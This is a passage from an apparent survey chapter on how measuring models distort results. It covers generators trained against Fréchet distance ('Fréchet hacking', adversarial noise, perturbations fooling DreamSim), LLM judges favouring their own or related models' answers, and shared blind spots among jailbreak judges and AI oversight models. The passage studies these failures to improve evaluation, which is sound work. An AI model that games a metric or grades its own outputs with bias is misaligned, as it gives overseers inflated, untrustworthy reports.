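A reliable estimate of the Fréchet distance takes about 50,000 images, and training a generator through that many images at once is impractical. A batch of about 1,000 is practical but too small to estimate Inception's 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the distance from many images but use only the newest batch to adjust the generator.

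Their method, FD-loss, starts from an existing generator. At each step, the generator makes 1,024 images and a frozen network extracts their features. The method calculates the batch's mean $\mu_{\text{batch}}$ and its second moment $M_{\text{batch}}$, the average of $zz^\top$ over the feature lists $z$. It then updates running averages and recovers the covariance $C_t$:

$$\mu_t=\beta\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad M_t=\beta M_{t-1}+(1-\beta)M_{\text{batch}},\qquad C_t=M_t-\mu_t\mu_t^\top$$

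With $\beta=0.999$, the averages mostly reflect roughly the last thousand batches, or about a million images. The Fréchet formula gives the distance between $\mu_t$ and $C_t$ and fixed statistics from the real training photographs. Training changes the generator to reduce that distance, treating earlier batches as constants.

The running averages are essential. When Yang and colleagues used only the current batch, the Inception distance of a small generator, pMF-B, rose from 3.31 to 3.84, but with the averages it fell to 0.81. Larger generators reached 0.72, compared with 1.68 for real validation photographs.

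A generator scoring better than new photographs doesn't by itself prove that the metric is wrong, but a blind vote provides stronger evidence. In the vote, 17 people compared grids of nine images and cast 2,929 votes in total. The most preferred generator, a version of pMF-H, has an Inception distance of 0.77, which is better than the real photographs' score, yet people chose the photographs more often. Training can therefore match the mean and covariance of Inception's features and still leave visible flaws in the images.

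### One generator, five training networks

To compare distances from different networks, Yang and colleagues divide each by the distance that real validation photographs get from the same network $\phi$:

$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi(G)=\frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(G,T)}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(V,T)}$$

Here $G$, $V$ and $T$ are the generated, validation and training images. Validation images score 1 by definition. Multiplying all of a network's features by a constant scales both distances by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. This removes one cause of the level shifts that Chandrasegaran and colleagues found between versions of DINOv2.

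*HistoFID* (2026), a study of pathology images, notes that the sample-size bias described earlier also depends on the generator and can change rankings. Yang and colleagues use 50,000 images in both $G$ and $V$, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

They fine-tuned copies of pMF-B on different networks and scored every copy with six networks. ConvNeXt is a newer image classifier, MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP, like CLIP, learned to match images with text. None of these copies trained on CLIP. Lower ratios are better.

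| Network used in training | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
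| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

On each of the five training networks, the copy trained on that network scores best. Inception and CLIP rank the five single-network copies in exactly opposite orders. CLIP may favour the SigLIP copy because the two networks learned in similar ways, but that wouldn't explain why the order of the other four copies also reverses.

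The copies trained on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP had worse Inception scores than the original generator. Yang and colleagues nevertheless judged from sample images that these copies produced better object structure than the Inception copy. The blind vote did not compare these copies, so it cannot confirm which ranking is right.

In a deliberate stress test, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned pMF-B at 100 times the usual learning rate to improve its Inception-based scores. The Inception Score, which is high when Inception's class predictions are confident and varied, reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs. The Inception distance improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But the images had unnatural colours and obvious artefacts, and the average ratio over the six networks rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

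### The six-network average as a test

Yang and colleagues propose this average as a more robust automatic metric than the Inception distance alone. Their best model, pMF-H trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE, scores 1.89. Three of the six networks therefore served as both training target and test. Splitting the published ratios shows the effect:

| pMF-H | Three training networks | Other three networks | All six |
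|---|---|---|---|
| Before FD-loss | 7.65 | 6.09 | 6.87 |
| After FD-loss | 1.09 | 2.69 | 1.89 |

The average ratio fell by 86% on the training networks and by 56% on the others. The improvement carries over to new networks, but the six-network average overstates it. The ratio, which measures how close the images are to real ones, also differs widely between the unseen networks. It is 0.57 for ConvNeXt and 5.77 for CLIP, so CLIP alone contributes about half of the six-network total.

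Including the training networks in the average can also change how a generator ranks against other systems. After FD-loss, another generator, JiT-H, averages 2.65 across all six networks, ahead of a competitor, REPA-E, at 3.04. On the three networks that FD-loss did not use, REPA-E leads with 3.33 to JiT-H's 4.44. REPA-E's own training used one of those three, DINOv2, but it still leads JiT-H if only the other two, ConvNeXt and CLIP, count. pMF-H stays ahead of REPA-E on both the six-network and three-network averages.

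Other researchers now use variants of the ratio. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) reports a six-network version and a five-network version without ConvNeXt. Leaving out ConvNeXt would raise pMF-H's score from 1.89 to 2.16 on the same images, so a paper that reports such an average needs to list the networks.

### Further tests of Fréchet training

Continued training can improve the target score while making another score worse. Gao, Zhou and colleagues call this "Fréchet hacking" in *AdvFD* (2026). When they trained the generator JiT-B on Inception features, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. In another experiment, they left the generator pMF-B unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The noise was clearly visible, yet it improved the Inception distance from 3.31 to 2.56.

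To fix this, they add a network that keeps learning to detect remaining differences between real and generated images. With it, JiT-H's average on the three unseen networks fell from 4.44 to 2.93, and pMF-H's fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

*Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) kept the same three training networks but changed the formula. Its method, MGFlow, describes the features with several Gaussian distributions instead of one. With MGFlow, the best version of pMF-H scored 1.45 on all six networks and 1.88 on the three not used in training, compared with 1.89 and 2.69 with FD-loss. Its Inception distance was worse, at 1.07 compared with 0.77. Some of FD-loss's advantage under Inception therefore seems specific to matching a single mean and covariance. Checking with another network only partly guards against this, because all six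 ratios use the same Fréchet formula.

Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space*, tested the effect on generators trained from scratch. They trained the generators by comparing whole sets of features, not just means and covariances. The features come from networks they trained to imitate Inception or DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, or from MAE networks trained with a given share of each image hidden. The scores are raw Fréchet distances, so they are comparable only within a column.

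| Features used in training | Inception | DINOv3 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 4.88 | 68.84 | 78.19 |
| DINOv3 | 3.60 | 43.87 | 17.07 |
| MAE, 75% hidden | 6.66 | 40.87 | 25.87 |
| MAE, 50% hidden | 3.46 | 57.48 | 31.02 |

When measured with Inception, the generator trained on Inception features scores better than the one trained on features from a masked autoencoder (MAE) with 75% of the input hidden. But its distance is three times the MAE-trained generator's when measured with CLIP, and Van Assel and colleagues found its images substantially worse.

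Training on Inception features did not produce the best Inception score either. To explain this, Van Assel and colleagues write the evaluation distance $J_\star$ as

$$J_\star=\hat J_\phi+(J_\star-J_\phi)+(J_\phi-\hat J_\phi)$$

where $J_\phi$ is the true distance under the training network and $\hat J_\phi$ is its estimate from one batch. Using similar networks for training and evaluation shrinks the first bracket. But the second grows if batches give unreliable estimates, and the Inception features gave the least stable training signals of all. Training on the evaluation network can therefore lead to worse images without even giving the best score.

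### Medical images and a test outside the metric

Researchers can check generated images without relying on another similarity network by testing whether the images are useful. Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, fine-tuned generators of medical scans against several feature networks. They then trained tumour-outlining models on the synthetic scans and tested them on real patients' scans. The table shows Dice scores as percentages. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas.

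| Network used in fine-tuning | Liver CT, LiTS dataset | Liver CT, MCT dataset | Brain MRI, enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| Inception | 44.5 | 55.8 | 65.3 |
| Inception trained on medical scans | 47.2 | 52.4 | 63.3 |
| BiomedCLIP | 47.7 | 62.9 | 66.9 |
| MedDINOv3 (abdominal CT) | 52.3 | 64.5 | not tested |
| MM-DINOv2 (brain MRI) | not tested | not tested | 65.5 |

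Fine-tuning on ordinary Inception features made the synthetic liver scans less useful than no fine-tuning. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the best network depends on the dataset, since MedDINOv3 came first on both liver datasets and BiomedCLIP on the brain scans. But they did not test MedDINOv3 on the brain scans, and BiomedCLIP came second on both liver datasets, so MedDINOv3 might have come first on all three. The two Inception networks are firmer evidence that rankings depend on the dataset, because their order reverses between the liver datasets. The main results use whichever network scored best on each dataset, apparently chosen using the same test scans, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too large.

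### Generators aligned with DINOv2

Measuring with DINOv2 instead of Inception is a less independent check when DINOv2 also helped train the generator. *Representation alignment* (REPA) trains a generator to bring its internal features closer to those of a pretrained image network. *Align & Invert* (2025) notes that the best model in earlier alignment work used DINOv2, and finds DINOv2 slightly better than CLIP in its own tests.

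The detailed results of Yang and colleagues allow a rough check. They scored the generator SiT-XL/2 with and without REPA:

| Scoring network | Without REPA | With REPA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 7.89 | 4.27 | 46% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.02 | 1.22 | 40% |
| SigLIP | 16.14 | 9.87 | 39% |
| Inception | 1.26 | 0.85 | 33% |
| MAE | 5.62 | 3.85 | 31% |
| CLIP | 17.69 | 12.65 | 28% |

The reduction is largest under DINOv2, which is what we would expect if DINOv2 overstated the benefit. But all six ratios fell by more than a quarter, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on scoring with DINOv2. Part of the difference may also come from guidance, which strengthens the match between an image and its requested category and was set differently in the two versions. In the experiment by Van Assel and colleagues, the generator trained on DINOv3 features came second under DINOv3 and first under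 CLIP, so there is no sign there either that DINOv3 inflates the score of a generator trained on its features.

The risk is greater with *representation autoencoders*, which let a generator work inside the feature space of a pretrained network. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) recommends the DINOv2 distance because, as mentioned earlier, it matches human judgement more closely. That match may not hold for a generator that works in DINOv2's own feature space. In Yang and colleagues' results, one such generator, RAE-XL, beats REPA-E under DINOv2 (2.11 against 2.44) but loses to it under CLIP (7.87 against 6.28).

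### Small crafted changes to an image

Optimisation can also target a single image. Earlier researchers had found that small, deliberately chosen changes could mislead LPIPS. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) showed the same for DreamSim in *LipSim*. They altered only the reference image in each triplet and measured how often each metric still agreed with people about which variant was closer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of size 0.5, spread evenly, shifts each pixel value by about a third of one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255.

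| Metric | No change | Size 0.5 | Size 1.0 | Size 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| DINO | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% |

LipSim uses a network whose embedding $f(x)$ has length one and never changes by more than the image does. This limits how far a small change $\delta$ can move the cosine distance $D$ between images $x$ and $y$:

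$$|D(x+\delta,y)-D(x,y)|=|(f(x+\delta)-f(x))^\top f(y)|\le\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\le\|\delta\|$$

The bound holds for every possible change, including ones that nobody has tried, so it can guarantee that a particular choice between two variants will not flip. For changes up to about 0.14 in size, the most robust version of LipSim provably keeps the correct answer on 66% of triplets. This robustness comes with lower agreement with people on unaltered images. DreamSim is the better choice for ordinary photographs, while LipSim is safer if someone may have adjusted the images to fool the metric.

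### Scores without direct optimisation

Optimisation tends to increase measurement error because it selects for high scores. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. A candidate that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better, and the other point is error. Picking the highest scorer from a larger pool tends to increase both quality and error, much as Best-of-N attacks gain from judge errors. Training can go further by creating outputs with unusually large errors.

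Yang and colleagues list 23 results for generators without FD-loss, which were optimised less directly for these distances. Across these results, the Inception and CLIP distances have a Spearman correlation of about 0.56, compared with −1 for the five copies of pMF-B that each trained on one network. Without direct optimisation, the two distances still agree only partly, but they no longer rank generators in opposite orders. The comparison isn't exact, because the five copies share a starting point and may differ less in true quality. The other generators also reflect years of tuning to the Inception distance, so the two distances might agree more on generators that nobody had tuned to either.

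## Measuring models related to the models they measure

A judge can favor some models over others even if nobody trained those models to score well with it. This can happen when the judge is the measured model itself or another model from the same developer, when the measured model was trained on text the judge generated, or when the two were trained on similar data and make similar mistakes. *Circularity*, the dependence of a measurement on the thing measured, matters most for rankings. As the formula for error rates showed, a judge with the same error rates for every system preserves their order, but a judge that errs more often in favor of related models may change it.

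### Judges that grade their own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over equally good ones from other sources. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested for it with summaries of news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each wrote summaries, then compared their own with those by the other two models and by humans. The prompts did not identify who wrote each summary.

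Comparing the judges with each other gives some evidence of self-preference, so the test did not rely on human ratings of quality. If GPT-4 picks its own summary over GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, GPT-3.5 applying the same standard would pick its own 40% of the time. For each pair of judges, the rates at which they picked their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so a difference in quality alone cannot explain them.

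Panickssery and colleagues suspected that judges favour their own text because they can recognise it. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy above 90%, and their self-preference rose with it. When labels named the wrong authors, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summaries labelled as their own in one of two collections of articles, but showed no clear change in the other. These results suggest that recognition contributes to self-preference but, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge, do not prove it.

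A judge may also choose its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where the right answer is known. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On mathematical problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answer were correct. But when its own answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still chose it 86% of the time.

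Both figures can be true because the model's answer was seldom the wrong one. If the model is right on 96 of 100 such problems and votes for itself on all 96, and also votes for itself on 86% of the other four, about 96.5% of its votes for itself are correct.

Even the 86% doesn't establish self-preference, because a model that cannot solve a problem may be unable to tell the right answer from a plausible wrong one, whoever wrote it. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's that was also worse than the reference. They measured self-preference as the judge's probability of choosing its own bad answer minus its probability of choosing the other model's.

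| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from another model's worse answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Factual questions | 18.7% | −12.6 points | 210 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |

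These figures are average probabilities rather than final verdicts, so they aren't directly comparable with the 86%. Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. In the summarisation task that Panickssery and colleagues used, none of it did for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Several of the larger Qwen and Llama judges still showed a clear preference for their own answers, especially on factual questions.

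The strongly negative values suggest that the control is imperfect, since GPT-4 probably isn't biased against its own summaries. The replacements only had to lose to the same reference, so they may have lost more narrowly than GPT-4's summaries did. Roytburg and colleagues found similar results with stricter matching, such as requiring the same wrong answer, though with more statistical noise.

### Inflated scores without favouritism

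A judge model can overrate its own answers without preferring its own text. Its wrong answers are all on questions it failed to solve, where it is a poor judge, whereas some of another model's wrong answers are on questions the judge can solve.

For example, suppose a judge accepts 50% of wrong answers to questions it cannot solve and 10% of wrong answers to questions it can. It then accepts 50% of its own wrong answers, but only 30% of those from a model whose errors are split evenly between the two kinds of question. If both models are right 70% of the time and the judge accepts every right answer, it scores itself at 85% and the other model at 79%. Roytburg and colleagues remove this effect by comparing answers to the same question. This is the right way to study why a judge favours itself, but the effect is still part of the error when the judge ranks models.

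In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured the total effect more directly. Twelve models answered prompts and then judged whether each answer met a list of yes-or-no criteria. A program could check the verdicts for code and for simple instructions such as "no commas". For each judge, they divided the share of failed criteria that it wrongly passed in its own answers by the share that it wrongly passed in unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

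On code, eight of the twelve ratios were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. But GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly, so its large ratio comes from two small error rates. On the simple instructions, only two ratios were significantly above 1.

Pombal and colleagues grouped the code answers by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them, to check whether stronger models' mistakes were just harder to spot. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, and the easiest group contained none of its answers. For GPT-oss-120B, the ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group. Difficulty explains little of the effect for GPT-5 but may explain much of it for GPT-oss-120B.

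The same models also judged answers from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. No program can check criteria such as tone, so the reference was a majority vote of five judges. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points above the reference on a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B 10.9 points above, and Llama 4 Maverick 0.2 points below.

Switching the judge from Gemma 3 27B to GPT-5 moves GPT-5's score by 10.4 points relative to Claude Sonnet 4.5's, enough to reverse a fairly close comparison. Most of that change comes from Gemma, whose score for GPT-5 is 7.5 points below the reference. The two Claude judges score GPT-5 above the reference, by 1.0 and 1.9 points, although they have no obvious reason to favour it. Some of the 4.6 points by which GPT-5 scores itself above the reference may therefore reflect real quality that the five reference judges missed.

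*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten judges score work without author labels and found no significant self-preference on average after controlling for quality. Kimi K2.6 scored its own work above others' by the largest margin, but nearly every judge also ranked that work among the best. The judges varied considerably, so an average near zero doesn't rule out self-preference in individual judges.

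### Models trained on a judge's outputs

A judge can be related to the measured models without being one of them. Developers often train a *student* model on answers written by a stronger model, and the student can pick up habits that the stronger model later favours as a judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *Preference Leakage*.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answered the same 30,000 prompts, and three copies of a small student model were each trained on one model's answers. The students had no earlier instruction training, because that data might have contained text from other judges. Each pair of students then answered two sets of test questions, and the two models that had supplied their training data judged which student's answers were better.

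Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate of student $i$ according to judge $j$, where each student has the same index as the model that wrote its training data. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}=\frac12\left(\frac{w_{ii}-\bar w_i}{\bar w_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-\bar w_j}{\bar w_j}\right),\qquad \bar w_i=\frac{w_{ii}+w_{ij}}{2},\quad \bar w_j=\frac{w_{jj}+w_{ji}}{2}$$

If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time according to GPT-4o and 40% according to Gemini, and there are no ties, the score is 20%. In this case, each judge ranks its own student first. The table shows results averaged over the two sets of questions.

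| The two judges, which also wrote the training data | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of the time with its related judge and 38% with the other. Better answers alone cannot explain this gap, because both judges compare the same answers and a better student should win with both. But all the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama judged their students similarly, so leakage seems to require judges with different preferences, and in the main experiment only Gemini's preferences differ from those of the other two.

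Less direct relationships had smaller effects. Li and colleagues tested these with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship between the judge and the source of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source was itself a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same developer and series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

The score also depended on how the student learned. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini chose between the student's own draft answers instead of writing answers for it to copy.

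Judges favoured their students even though they did little or no better than guessing when asked to identify them. A small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the training had left recognisable traces. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting habits instead lowered it to 9.8%. Style and formatting seem to account for much of the effect, though rewriting could also blur real differences in quality.

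A further test compared GPT-4's judgments with human preferences to separate favouritism from quality. Each pair of answers included one from a related student model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 chose the student's answer when people preferred the other one 17.8 percentage points more often than it made the opposite error. The errors favoured the students, but this does not prove that the students' training caused them. The result would look the same if GPT-4 rates polished answers higher than people do and these students happen to write them.

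### Shared mistakes between unrelated models

Two models can also make the same mistakes with no known connection between them. To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) for multiple-choice questions. It corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, but uses the probability that each model gives to every option:

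$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_o p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, and $p_1(o\mid x)$ and $p_2(o\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$ on question $x$. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the models pick the same option. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

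Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly and always give their chosen option a probability of 1. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × ¼ = 1%, so they would agree on 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, CAPA ($\kappa_p$) is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.40. Unlike a measure that only records right and wrong, CAPA does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

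Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure the models' accuracy and their similarity to the judges. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%, the opposite of the judge's ranking.

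Models similar to a judge might get higher marks from it because they are more accurate, since accurate models also resemble good judges. Goel and colleagues tested this by controlling for the models' accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks fell but remained significant for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. The control may be incomplete, because a model's accuracy can differ between multiple-choice and free-text answers.

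Goel and colleagues call the effect *affinity bias*, by analogy with interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. Shared mistakes may be enough to explain it, without any such favouritism. A judge that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will mark "Sydney" as correct whichever model wrote it, so any model that makes the same mistake gains a point. The same mechanism can inflate a judge's score for itself and for every model with similar gaps in its knowledge.

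They also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. A strong judge from another company avoids self-preference in the narrow sense, but it may still share mistakes with the strongest models it measures.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Researchers often use several judges and take a majority vote, which works well if the judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges has an error rate $e$ and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

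$$3e^2(1-e)+e^3$$

If three judges each err on 20% of the items and their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on 10.4%, about half the error rate of one judge. If all three err on the same items, the majority is wrong on 20%, and the second and third judges add nothing. The majority can even be wrong more often than a single judge. If each pair of judges errs together on a different 10% of the items, every judge is wrong on 20% of the items, but the majority is wrong on 30%.

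Unanimous verdicts are also less reliable when errors overlap. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.8%, so about 1.5% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. If their errors are identical, every verdict is unanimous and 20% are wrong. Researchers cannot tell from the level of agreement alone whether errors overlap, because three excellent judges would also agree nearly always. Detecting *shared blind spots*, errors that several models make on the same inputs, requires an outside check.

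The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* provide such a check. The study measured agreement among its four jailbreak judges with a *concordance score*, which is 1 when all four agree, about 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. On several of the 100 harmful requests, average concordance was close to 1, but the judges' verdicts consistently differed from the human labels.

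The study then selected outputs on which three of the judges had all disagreed with the human label, and tested the fourth judge on them. One judge's accuracy fell from 0.54 on the full test set to 0.17 on these outputs, another's from 0.59 to 0.30 and a third's from 0.51 to 0.23. If the judges' errors were independent, accuracy would have been about the same on both sets.

The judges may share particular blind spots, but a common tendency to raise false alarms could also produce this result. A judge that flags 90% of harmful outputs and 82% of harmless ones is right 54% of the time on a balanced test. If four such judges have independent errors within each class, an output that three of them get wrong is almost certainly harmless, and the fourth is right about it only about 18% of the time. Such a tendency is plausible here, since another judge had already flagged every output in the audit.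 Either explanation would account for why combining the four judges helped so little.

Mistaken human labels could also explain part of the fall. Labelling mistakes are most likely to turn up among outputs where every judge contradicts the label. The researchers disagreed with the outside labellers 5% of the time. If 5% of the labels in this test were wrong, and all four judges were right on exactly those outputs, a judge's accuracy could fall from 0.54 to about 0.34 without any other overlap in errors. A fall to 0.17 without other overlap would require a higher rate of labelling mistakes.

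Ambiguity is harder to rule out. All four judges could contradict the same label because of the difference, described earlier, between compliance and usable harmful information. Having people label only these outputs again, without seeing the first labels, would help to separate the explanations.

Panels can still be useful when their members are accurate and varied. Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of five judges from different developers on the simple instructions that a program could check. The majority vote was at least as accurate as each member and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Most of the benefit came from including good judges and less from having different developers, so adding a weak judge for variety may help little.

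### DreamSim and CLIP models

The same concern applies to image metrics. DreamSim contains CLIP and DINO backbones, and Zimmermann and colleagues used it to rank 835 vision models, including several CLIP models.

A unit in a CLIP model might respond to images that tend to have similar captions, such as photos of a wedding cake and an empty church. DreamSim could place these images close together because its backbones learned the same association from captions. The unit would then score as easy to interpret, even if people could not see what the images had in common. Tuning DreamSim on human judgements might not remove such associations, since it changed little of each backbone.

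Zimmermann and colleagues report no test of whether DreamSim favours CLIP models, but their comparison with human scores is some indirect evidence that it does not favour them strongly. DreamSim closely matched the human averages for nine models, two of which are CLIP models, and the match would have been weaker if it had greatly inflated the scores of those two. LPIPS and DISTS, whose backbones had no CLIP training, matched the human averages about equally well.

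However, two models are too few to reveal a small bonus, and the averages are so close that a small bonus could matter. Most of the CLIP models in the survey also had further training on ImageNet and have no human scores. A direct test would be to score the same units using only DreamSim's DINO backbone and check whether the CLIP models fell in the ranking. If they did, people could do the two-choice task on the units whose scores dropped most, which would show whether DreamSim had overrated those units or the DINO version had underrated them.

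## Testing and reporting sensitivity to the measuring model

To test whether a finding depends on the measuring model, researchers state exactly what they claim, choose a second measuring model that is likely to make different errors, adjust its thresholds, re-score the same outputs and report which claims still hold. Re-scoring the CLIP models with only DreamSim's DINO backbone would be one example.

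### From a claim to a test

A claim about a level, such as "DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints 75% of the time", fails if another reasonable instrument gives a very different number. Young cites an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 that reported 39%, whereas the Sonnet judge gave 74.8% and the pipeline 94.8%. The earlier evaluation also used different prompts and another version of the model, so the classifier may not explain the whole gap. A claim about order fails only if another instrument reverses the order of two models. A choice of items, such as a list of the ten most interpretable features, fails if another instrument produces a different ten, even if the average score stays the same.

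The second measuring model should differ from the first in training data and design, because similar models tend to share errors. Comparing two sizes of DINOv2, or two judges from one developer, is therefore a weak test. At least one comparison should keep the prompt and the definition fixed, since otherwise a change in the result could come from either the model or the question. In automated interpretability, a run without the descriptions also shows how much of the score comes from the test items alone. Researchers should choose the measuring models before they see any results, so that they cannot keep only the ones that agree.

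Each instrument also needs its own cut-offs, which is why Mukku and colleagues recalibrated theirs. Setting the cut-offs so that every instrument flags the same share of items takes less work, but it forces the levels to agree and so can test only claims about order or choice. Another option is to try many cut-offs. Mukku and colleagues moved the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.80 with their default network, and the three leading methods kept their order on exhaustivity throughout.

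Re-scoring also requires stored outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new jailbreak experiments because existing logs were not detailed enough for their analysis. Useful records include every attempt and output, not only those the first judge flagged.

The last step is to report each comparison with an interval. When two models answered the same questions, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends a paired bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws questions at random with replacement, keeps both models' answers to each question together, and recalculates the difference between the models. The spread of these differences gives the interval.

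### Four models and three classifiers

The table illustrates this for claims about order. It gives the percentage of traces that each classifier marked as faithful for four of Young's twelve models.

| Measured model | Traces | Pattern search | Pipeline | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 899 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 997 | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
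| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |

Four models make six pairs. For rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ from $n_1$ and $n_2$ traces, the approximate 95% margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

The next table gives the first model's rate minus the second's, in percentage points.

| Pair | Pattern search | Pipeline | Sonnet judge | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
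| DeepSeek and Qwen | −3.1 ± 1.7 | −1.3 ± 1.1 | +21.6 ± 3.2 | No |
| DeepSeek and OLMo | +27.9 ± 3.3 | +25.7 ± 3.0 | +8.9 ± 3.1 | Yes |
| DeepSeek and Seed | +67.9 ± 3.8 | +60.5 ± 4.0 | +50.2 ± 4.3 | Yes |
| Qwen and OLMo | +31.0 ± 3.0 | +27.0 ± 2.8 | −12.7 ± 3.5 | No |
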